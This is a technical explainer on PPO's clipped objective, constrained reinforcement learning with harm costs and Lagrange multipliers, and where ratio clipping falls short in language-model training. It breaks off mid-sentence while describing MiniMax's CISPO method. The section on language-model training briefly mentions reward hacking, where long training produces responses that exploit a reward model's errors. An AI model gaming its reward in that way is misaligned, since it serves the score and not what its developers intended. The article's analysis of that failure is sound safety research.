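# Clipped policy-gradient objectives with harm and safety constraints

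## Background on policy gradients, constraints and language-model training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Developers have used it on games and simulated robots, and now use it to refine language models that have already learned to predict text. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which a team at OpenAI published in 2017, is one of its standard algorithms. PPO improves the system in small steps and "clips" the training objective to remove the incentive for too large a change on one batch of data. The clip depends only on the size of the change, not on whether it makes the system safer or more harmful. Researchers have therefore combined clipped methods with a separate harm score and a limit on its average.

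### The policy gradient

A reinforcement-learning problem consists of states, actions and rewards. For a simulated robot, the state might hold the position and speed of every joint, and the action the force at each motor. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. After every action the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state, which depends only on the current state and the action. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. The return is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

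$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the policy can expect from state $s$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

If a policy collects a total reward of 10 on average from some state, and 12 when it begins by turning left, then turning left has an advantage of 2. A positive advantage means that an action scored better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, which may itself be poor.

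A neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ computes the policy. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move those parameters so that expected return rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points in the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the step is larger when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

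Lambert derives the policy-gradient formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The objective is the average total reward over possible runs, each weighted by its probability $p_\theta$. Because $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, the gradient of this objective is also an average, which developers can estimate by sampling runs. The log-probability of a run is a sum of terms for the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Only the terms for the policy's choices depend on $\theta$, so developers don't need a model of the environment. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ from the return makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its expected value.

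### Reusing a batch

The formula holds for actions sampled from the current policy, so strictly every gradient step would need fresh data, which are slow to generate. Models that reason at length can produce answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Lambert describes generation as the bottleneck in training them. Practitioners therefore often take several gradient steps on each batch.

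After the first of these steps the data are stale, since they come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The standard correction weights each sample by the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the updated policy chooses it with probability 0.3, the sample is weighted by $\rho_t = 1.5$. The average of $\rho_t A_t$ over the batch is the surrogate objective, which is used in place of the true expected return.

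This repair is partial because it reweights the actions but keeps the states that the old policy visited. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) proved in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that the worst-case error grows with the distance between the two policies. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that, in practice, taking many steps on the same data with the plain policy-gradient objective often leads to "destructively large policy updates". PPO clips the ratio so that moving it outside a narrow interval around 1 does not improve the objective further.

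Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common practice. Training for Tülu 3, an open family of language models, used four for the smaller models but one for the largest, to keep training stable. Data can also be stale before the first step because, in large systems, some machines generate text while others update the parameters, and the generating machines may hold an older copy. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities.

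### Training a language model

A language model fits this scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the current state with that token appended. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this token-level view. Many implementations instead treat a whole response as one action with one reward. In both cases, developers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 because the score applies to the complete response.

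That score may come from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgement. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers asked contractors to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. They trained the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores gave the log-odds of a person preferring the first to the second. This training depends only on differences, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

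When answers are definitely right or wrong, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) checked mathematical answers by rule and ran programs against test cases. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because long training tends to produce responses that exploit a reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

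In each training cycle of DeepSeek's recipe, the current policy generated 8,192 responses, 16 to each question. The checker scored the responses, and DeepSeek computed advantages from the scores. DeepSeek then split the responses at random into 16 mini-batches and took one gradient step on each. By the last step, the policy had been updated 15 times since it generated the responses. The updated policy then generated the next batch.

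Most recipes that use a reward model also penalise movement away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives for PPO, the reward at each token becomes

$$r_t = r_\varphi - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $r_\varphi$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own text, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. OpenAI's team added the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Its strength differs widely between recipes: DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04 in its 2024 work and 0.001 a year later, and Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty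 altogether.

PPO turns scores into advantages with a learned value function, typically another network about as large as the policy, which predicts at each token the return still to come. The basic ingredient is the prediction error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Implementations commonly add up these errors over later tokens with shrinking weights, a method called generalised advantage estimation. The extra network takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, since a reward model usually scores only the final token.

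Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does without the value function. The policy generates a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response competes with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. GRPO uses these advantages in a PPO-style clipped objective and puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. The group comparison can also be used without the clip, and *OR Else* (2026) pairs it with a different loss.

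### From a mixed reward to a constraint

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 950 are benign and 50 seek something harmful. It cannot always tell them apart, so more caution also means fewer benign answers. Training could arrive at any of these policies:

| Policy | Benign requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 940 | 40 |
| Moderate | 920 | 10 |
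| Strict | 850 | 2 |

The developers use a single reward of +1 for each benign answer and $-w$ for each harmful one. With $w = 0.5$, the permissive policy scores highest, with 920 points against 915 for the moderate policy and 849 for the strict one. The moderate policy scores highest with $w = 1$, and the strict one with $w = 10$. Harmful answers make up 4% of the total under the permissive policy, 1% under the moderate one and 0.2% under the strict one. The reward doesn't specify these percentages. They depend on how many benign answers are lost at each degree of caution, which the developers learn only after training. The effect of a given weight can also change from one run to the next. If a new reward model gives +2 for the same benign answers, $w = 1$ selects the permissive policy and harmful answers quadruple.

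Training methods used in practice have this gap. *DeepSeek-R1* assigns each general prompt to a helpfulness set or a safety set and uses the matching reward model, but this does not guarantee any particular rate of harm in the final model. OpenAI's researchers told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

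Developers can search for a suitable weight by trial and error, but each trial requires a full training run. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, gives the example of a network that should keep half of its parameters. The search began with one weight that kept 25% and another that kept 85%, and it took five more steps. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports the corresponding trade-off for harm, using Llama and Qwen models with the best of several sampled responses selected. Weights below a calibrated value broke the harm limit, while higher weights met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

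A constrained Markov decision process states the limit outright. It adds a cost $c$, which scores harm separately from reward, and a threshold $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is expected total reward and $J_C$ is expected total cost. If a harmful answer has cost 1 and any other response has cost 0, then $d = 0.01$ selects the moderate policy, and doubling the reward scale does not change that choice. Because the threshold limits an average, the moderate policy meets a 1% limit across all requests even though it answers a fifth of the harmful ones.

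Cost has its own value function and its own advantage, which is positive when an action is more harmful than the policy's average. PPO-Lagrangian, the method that *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) builds on, learns separate value functions for reward and cost. To combine the two signals, such methods rewrite the constrained problem as a Lagrangian, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

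$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. While expected cost exceeds $d$, the bracket is positive and minimising over $\lambda$ raises it, so cost counts for more in the next policy update. When expected cost is below $d$, $\lambda$ falls, reaching zero if the limit does not bind. Methods differ in how they adjust $\lambda$. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same scheme to a language model, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost.

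The multiplier $\lambda$ also measures how many benign answers the assistant gives up for each harmful answer it avoids. Suppose the assistant's developers tighten the limit to 5 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Going from the moderate to the strict policy gives up 70 benign answers to avoid 8 harmful ones, so $\lambda$ settles at 70/8, or 8.75. At this value, the two policies score equally once harmful answers are penalized, and the best solution chooses between them at random so that harmful answers average exactly 5 per 1,000 requests.

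### Limits on updates, drift and harm

A single training run may contain all of the following limits, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| What it limits | What it compares | Usual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one update | Updated policy and the policy that generated the batch | Ratio clipping or a trust region |
| Total drift | Current policy and the reference model | KL penalty with weight $\beta$ |
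| Harm | Expected cost and the threshold $d$ | Cost term with multiplier $\lambda$ |

Clipping limits the size of the update for each batch separately, so small increases can add up. If each batch raised the probability of a harmful token by only a fifth, 37 batches would raise it from 0.001 to about 0.85. Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, because the ratio is still 1 when the gradient is computed.

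If the reference model answers harmful requests, a penalty on drift from it pulls the trained policy back towards answering them. The reference model can also change during training. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained drift only within each 400-step stretch and not over the whole run.

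Only the cost threshold refers to harm, but it relies on the limit on update size. Achiam and colleagues put both into one update, which maximises the reward advantage while keeping predicted cost below $d$ and the KL divergence from the previous policy below a step size $\delta$. The prediction uses states that the previous policy visited, so it is dependable only for nearby policies. They proved that true cost can overshoot the threshold by at most

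$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the bound is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, much too loose to certify a system as safe. It does shrink as the steps get smaller, which is why a method that promises to respect a harm threshold also needs some control over how far each update moves.

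## How clipping limits a policy update

Updates need a size limit for the sake of reward as well as cost. The exact gain from replacing an old policy with a new one is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here the new policy chooses the actions, but the advantages are the old policy's. Developers can't compute this gain from existing data, so they use the surrogate objective, which keeps the old policy's states. Summed over a run, it is

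$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho_t A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

At the old policy, the surrogate and the true gain have the same value and the same gradient, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved how far apart the two can drift:

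$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. The total variation distance between the policies in a given state is the amount of probability that the update shifts from some actions to others, and $\alpha$ is the largest such distance over all states. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the largest gain that the surrogate can predict but quadruples the allowance for error.

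With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest predictable gain is $200\,\alpha A_{\max}$ and the allowance is about $39{,}600\,\alpha^2 A_{\max}$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only when the update shifts less than about half a percentage point of probability in every state. Training with such small steps would be very slow, so the practical method in the same paper, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence between the two policies below a chosen limit. The policies within that limit form the trust region.

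KL divergence is a reasonable stand-in because $\alpha^2$ is at most half the KL divergence in each state. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this result to restate the bound. But TRPO limits the average KL divergence over states, which does not bound the divergence in the worst state, so the strict guarantee no longer holds. TRPO also needs information about the curvature of the KL divergence, which makes each update computationally demanding. PPO's clip is a substitute that takes less computation.

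### Why large updates fail

The advantages in a batch apply to the old policy. Turning left may be worth 2 points if the robot then acts as it did before, but the update may also change what the robot does after the turn. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, showed that the first step on each batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step and that the direction of later steps becomes less reliable. They proved that the error in the direction is at most proportional to the distance the parameters have moved since the data were collected.

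Their convergence theorem shows the trade-off. After $C$ batches with $K$ steps each at learning rate $\eta$, the smallest squared gradient reached so far is at most

$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1) R^2 G^2$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the best possible return, and $R$ and $G$ are constants of the problem. A small gradient means that no nearby change would improve the policy much. Going from 4 to 16 steps per batch divides the first term by 4 and multiplies the second by 22. Reusing data therefore pays off only while the steps are small. The theorem covers a simplified clip that disregards the sign of the advantage.

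Ratios can also let a single lucky outcome dominate the batch. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.001 and the updated policy chooses it with probability 0.05, the ratio is 50, and the sample counts as much as fifty samples with a ratio of 1. The weight is correct on average, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that such weights can cause sudden shifts in the policy and the loss of skills it had already learned.

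A bad update also makes the next batch of data worse, because the policy generates its own training data. If an update moves the policy to a region without reward, the samples it collects there contain little information about how to recover.

### The clipped objective

Schulman and colleagues introduced the following objective in 2017:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\Big)\right]$$

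The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is in the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest endpoint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy turned left with probability 0.2. New probabilities of 0.14, 0.22 and 0.30 correspond to ratios of 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5. For advantages of +2 and −2, the objective takes these values:

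| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the sample's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the probability |
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Raises the probability |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | Lowers the probability |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the probability |

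A sample's gradient is zero when its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, or when its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. In either case, the update has already moved the probability by more than 20% in the direction the advantage favours. If the ratio has moved outside 0.8 to 1.2 in the opposite direction, the gradient still pushes it back.

The minimum makes the objective pessimistic. It caps the credit at 2.4 for a large change that looks good, but counts the full −3.0 for one that looks bad. The clipped objective therefore never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. On the first update for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Schulman and colleagues found that the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old policy. Moving further in the same direction would have lowered it. The objective is pessimistic only relative to the surrogate, so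 it can still be too optimistic about the true return if the advantage estimates are wrong.

In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) removed the minimum and kept only the clipped term. In the first row of the table, the clipped term is a constant 1.6, so it provides no gradient to restore the probability of a good action that other samples have pushed down. Training failed on every simulated robotics task they tried.

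### The 2017 comparison

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with other limits on seven simulated robotics tasks. They ran each setting three times per task, for 21 runs of one million steps each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ratio clipped to 0.8–1.2 ($\epsilon = 0.2$) | 0.82 |
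| Ratio clipped to 0.9–1.1 ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 0.76 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Ratio clipped to 0.7–1.3 ($\epsilon = 0.3$) | 0.70 |
| None | −0.39 |

The KL penalties in this comparison measure distance from the policy that generated the batch, not from a fixed reference model. The adaptive version doubles the penalty's weight after an update that moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance, and halves it after one that moves the policy less than two thirds of the target distance.

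The score without any limit is negative because of one task, a running robot called half cheetah, on which training produced a policy much worse than random. The evidence for limiting the update in some way is much stronger than the evidence for clipping in particular. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.08 higher than the best KL penalty, a smaller gap than the 0.12 between clipping at 0.2 and clipping at 0.3.

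### What the clip does not prevent

Every ratio is still 1 at the first step on each batch, so clipping has no effect and the step is identical to one on the unclipped surrogate, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). The step's size depends on the learning rate and on how steep the objective is, and it can move the policy well outside the clipping interval.

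Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) give a small example of this failure in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*. The action is a single number, and the reward has one peak near −0.9 and is pure noise outside the range −1.0 to −0.8. A policy with a bell-shaped distribution, trained with the clipped objective, quickly settled on the peak. But as its distribution narrowed, samples far from the centre produced increasingly large gradients, and around the tenth update the policy began to drift away from the peak. By then its distribution was so narrow that it was very unlikely to sample the peak again, and the reward did not recover.

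On later steps, the clip removes the gradient that would push a sample's ratio further out, but it does not hold the ratio in place. All the samples share one set of parameters, so a step that raises the probability of one action can also raise the ratio of another that is already past 1.2. Optimisers with momentum can also move a clipped ratio further out, because they carry earlier gradients forward. Wang and colleagues derived the condition under which a step does this and found that it held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on all their robotics tasks. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the interval by the end of an update.

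The rest of the distribution can change a lot even when the sampled action's ratio stays inside the interval. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the batch contains only the first. If the new probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the sampled action still has a ratio of 1, but the third action has become 25 times as likely. Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the old and new policies in a state can grow without limit while the sampled action's ratio stays inside the interval. The problem is more serious for language models because they choose among many thousands of tokens.

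Engstrom and colleagues measured PPO's probability ratios and the KL divergence between successive policies on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. The largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average KL divergence stayed within the bound set for TRPO. A well-tuned PPO run can therefore stay close to the old policy on average while changing some probabilities a great deal.

Developers can add other safeguards besides clipping. According to OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. The accompanying code allows up to 80 gradient steps per batch, but stops early if the average KL divergence grows too large. Wang and colleagues changed the objective in their version, Truly PPO, to subtract a KL penalty once the policy has left the trust region in a direction that looks beneficial. The penalty's gradient pulls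 the policy back towards the old one. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, Truly PPO reached the target score in 244,000 steps, compared with 454,000 for PPO, and its average reward late in training was about 25% higher. On the easier task Swimmer, its average reward was slightly lower than PPO's.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replaced the clip with a smooth penalty:

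$$\rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

For a positive advantage and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the smooth-penalty term is highest at a ratio of 1.2, and beyond that point its gradient pushes the ratio back toward 1.2. In experiments that trained language models on mathematics problems and varied how many times each batch was reused, clipped GRPO became unstable at around 8 passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The smooth penalty stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, though its reward rose more slowly at first.

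Small updates can also add up to a bad policy. In another experiment by Hsu and colleagues, a policy chose among 100 actions. Half gave no reward, nearly all the others gave about 0.5, and the best action gave 1. Early batches often missed the best action, so each update raised the probabilities of the mediocre actions by up to a factor of $1+\epsilon$ and made the best one less likely to be sampled next. PPO settled on mediocre actions in about half of the runs. With a learning rate 100 times lower, it still failed in 15% of runs, while a version with a KL penalty instead of the clip succeeded in all 20 runs.

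### How much the clip contributes

Standard PPO software contains many features beyond the clipped objective. It rescales rewards, normalises the inputs, gradually lowers the learning rate and initialises the network in a particular way. Engstrom and colleagues separated these details from the clip by training at least 80 policies for each combination of method and task:

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
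|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without the clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the extra details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Removing the extra details lowered PPO's score on all three tasks, and by more than removing the clip did. Adding them to TRPO closed most of its gap with PPO on two tasks and put it well ahead of PPO on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that these details account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, and that PPO without clipping often matches the standard version. The second conclusion fits the results on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the clipped version was clearly better.

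Wang and colleagues disputed the wider conclusion. When they removed the clip or widened the interval to $\epsilon = 0.6$, performance fluctuated widely and training failed on every robotics task they tried.

Learning rates probably explain the difference. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method, and their unclipped runs used policy learning rates roughly five to eight times lower than those of standard PPO. The lower rates limited the size of each update in place of the clip. In the 2017 comparison, the learning rate and most other settings stayed the same when the clip was removed. Together, the experiments suggest that training needs some control over the size of each update, and that clipping provides it at settings where an unclipped method would break down.

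### What recent theory guarantees

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analysed a version closer to practice, in which the value function is also still learning and each batch serves for several updates. They bounded the average squared gradient over training by a sum of errors. The part due to clipping is proportional to

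$$\kappa\left(1+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest average KL divergence that any update may reach. For a fixed $\kappa$, reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes this term 3.4 times as large. A narrower interval can cancel the gradients of more samples, and the remaining samples may point in a different direction from the whole batch. A smaller $\epsilon$ is thus not automatically the more cautious choice, although the result is only an upper bound and the actual error need not follow it.

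Su and colleagues assume that the KL limit holds rather than deriving it from the clip. A developer who relies on the theorem therefore needs a separate way to enforce the limit, and stopping early based on a measured KL divergence is not enough without further checks. The theorem's other conditions exclude unrestricted neural networks. Even when every condition holds and developers tighten the KL limit as training lengthens, halving the theorem's error bound takes nearly six times as many updates.

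*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the clip's role from that of a KL penalty. It studies a basic policy-gradient method that starts from a model with a reasonable chance of producing the best response. In a constructed case, average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and recovery then takes an exponentially large number of steps. This happens even with exact gradients, so noise is not the cause.

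In the analysis of simplified language-model policies, a strong KL penalty prevented this collapse. The penalty was measured from a reference model that developers regularly replace with the latest policy. Adding the clip reduced the number of samples needed to handle large ratios, but did not directly improve the optimisation.

### A harmful action with a positive advantage

These results concern how reliably training raises the reward, regardless of which behaviour is rewarded. Suppose a language model answers a certain kind of harmful request 5% of the time and refuses otherwise. The reward model scores the answers above the refusals, so answering has a positive advantage. If each response is treated as a single action, the first gradient step on a batch raises the probability of answering exactly as it would without clipping.

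If every update moves the probability to the upper edge of the interval, the first batch with $\epsilon = 0.2$ raises it from 5% to 6%. The increases compound, and the probability passes 50% after 13 batches, or after 25 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. A harmless response with the same probability and advantage would follow the same path, because the formula uses nothing else about the response.

The clip also slows the correction if the developers then change the reward so that answering has a negative advantage. Each batch can lower the probability of answering by only a fifth before the gradient becomes zero, so reducing it from 50% to 1% takes 18 batches.

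## Where ratio clipping falls short in language models

Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary have tiny probabilities at any position. In this setting, the clip blocks some updates that barely change the policy and allows others that change it a lot.

### One token as a measure of the whole distribution

The sampled token's ratio does carry some information about the whole distribution, because the total variation distance in a state is half the average deviation of the ratio from 1:

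$$D_{\text{TV}}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big]$$

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the clip uses a single sample in place of this average. The sample is noisy, and its value depends heavily on the token's starting probability.

In their example, one update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, and another lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80. The first has a ratio of 100, so PPO removes its gradient when the advantage is positive, although less than one percentage point of probability has moved. The second has a ratio of about 0.81, which is within the clipping range for $\epsilon = 0.2$, so PPO keeps its gradient although 19 percentage points have moved to other tokens.

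*Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same imbalance in terms of KL divergence. A token with old probability $p$ contributes roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}p(\rho-1)^2$ to the divergence. Ratio clipping applies the same limits to every token, but at a ratio of 1.2, a token that started at probability 0.8 contributes about 0.016 and one that started at 0.01 contributes about 0.0002, an eightieth as much.

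No single value of $\epsilon$ suits both low-probability and high-probability tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *BandPO* that a token with probability 0.08 would need an $\epsilon$ of about 5 to rise by 0.4 in one update. With an $\epsilon$ that large, clipping does not limit how far a token with probability 0.8 can rise.

### What the guarantee says about long responses

The improvement bound for TRPO divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$, so it is useless for language models, where $\gamma$ is usually 1. Qi and colleagues derived a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens with one reward at the end:

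$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L' - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\alpha^2$$

Here $L'$ is the gain that the surrogate predicts, $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward, and $\alpha$ is again the largest total variation distance in any state. Doubling the response length roughly quadruples the allowance for error. Since $L'$ can't exceed $2\xi T\alpha$, the bound can guarantee an improvement only when $\alpha$ is below $1/(T-1)$. This limit is about 0.1 percentage points for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.01 for one of 10,000.

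Qi and colleagues also proved a bound that subtracts a penalty of $4\xi\bar{D}$ instead, where $\bar{D}$ is the expected sum of the total variation distances along a response. This penalty grows only in proportion to length if the average change per token stays the same, and one bad state can't dominate it. However, the surrogate can predict a gain of at most $2\xi\bar{D}$, half the penalty, so the bound can limit how much damage an update does but can never guarantee an improvement.

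The clip acts on each token's ratio separately, so changes in probability can compound over a longer phrase. If every ratio in a ten-token phrase reaches 1.2, the phrase becomes about six times as likely.

### Two programs, two probabilities

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, find that the generation and training programs compute different probabilities because of numerical precision, the order of additions and other implementation details. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, are affected most because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through.

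If $p$ is the training program's probability for a token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

Suppose $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ is 1.5. A token with probability 0.99 then has a ratio of 1.005, but a token with probability 0.01 has a ratio of 1.495, which is outside the clipping interval before any training step. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the ratios start at exactly 1 only if the same computation produces both probabilities.

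Developers can recompute the old probabilities with the training program, which keeps the mismatch out of the clipped ratio, or use the ones the generating program recorded. Neither choice removes the problem. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares both with a generating program built to match the training program exactly. With clipped GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the matched system held a training reward of about 0.93. The reward fell to about 0.4 with recorded probabilities and ended near zero with recomputed ones. In an early stretch of training with recorded probabilities, the probabilities of 17.3% of sampled tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when the programs matched.

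The mismatch can cause this even without clipping. In the same paper, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with an unclipped method and one update per batch. The model's reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 with ordinary generation software but reached 0.753 with matched software.

Some developers reduce the discrepancy directly. MiniMax reported in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that reward did not grow until it raised the numerical precision of the model's output layer, which increased the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99. Others reweight each token by $k$ and cap the weight, since a few large values can dominate the gradient. Yu and colleagues tighten the cap as the token's probability rises. Their method had the best average across five mathematics benchmarks for each of the three models they trained.

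### A wider interval, or no cut-off

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced Clip-Higher, which raises only the upper end of the interval, from 1.2 to 1.28. Before the change, the model's responses became nearly identical early in training, and the tokens clipped at the upper bound mostly had probabilities below 0.2. The lower bound was left alone because reducing it could drive the probabilities of such tokens to zero. Clip-Higher kept responses more varied and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36 to 38. The complete recipe raised it from 30 to 50, so Clip-Higher accounts for a small part of the gain. It also does little for the rarest tokens, since one with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012.

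MiniMax took a different route after finding that words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, were rare in its base model and lost their gradients after the first update on each batch. Its method, CISPO, keeps every token's gradient and caps only the weight:

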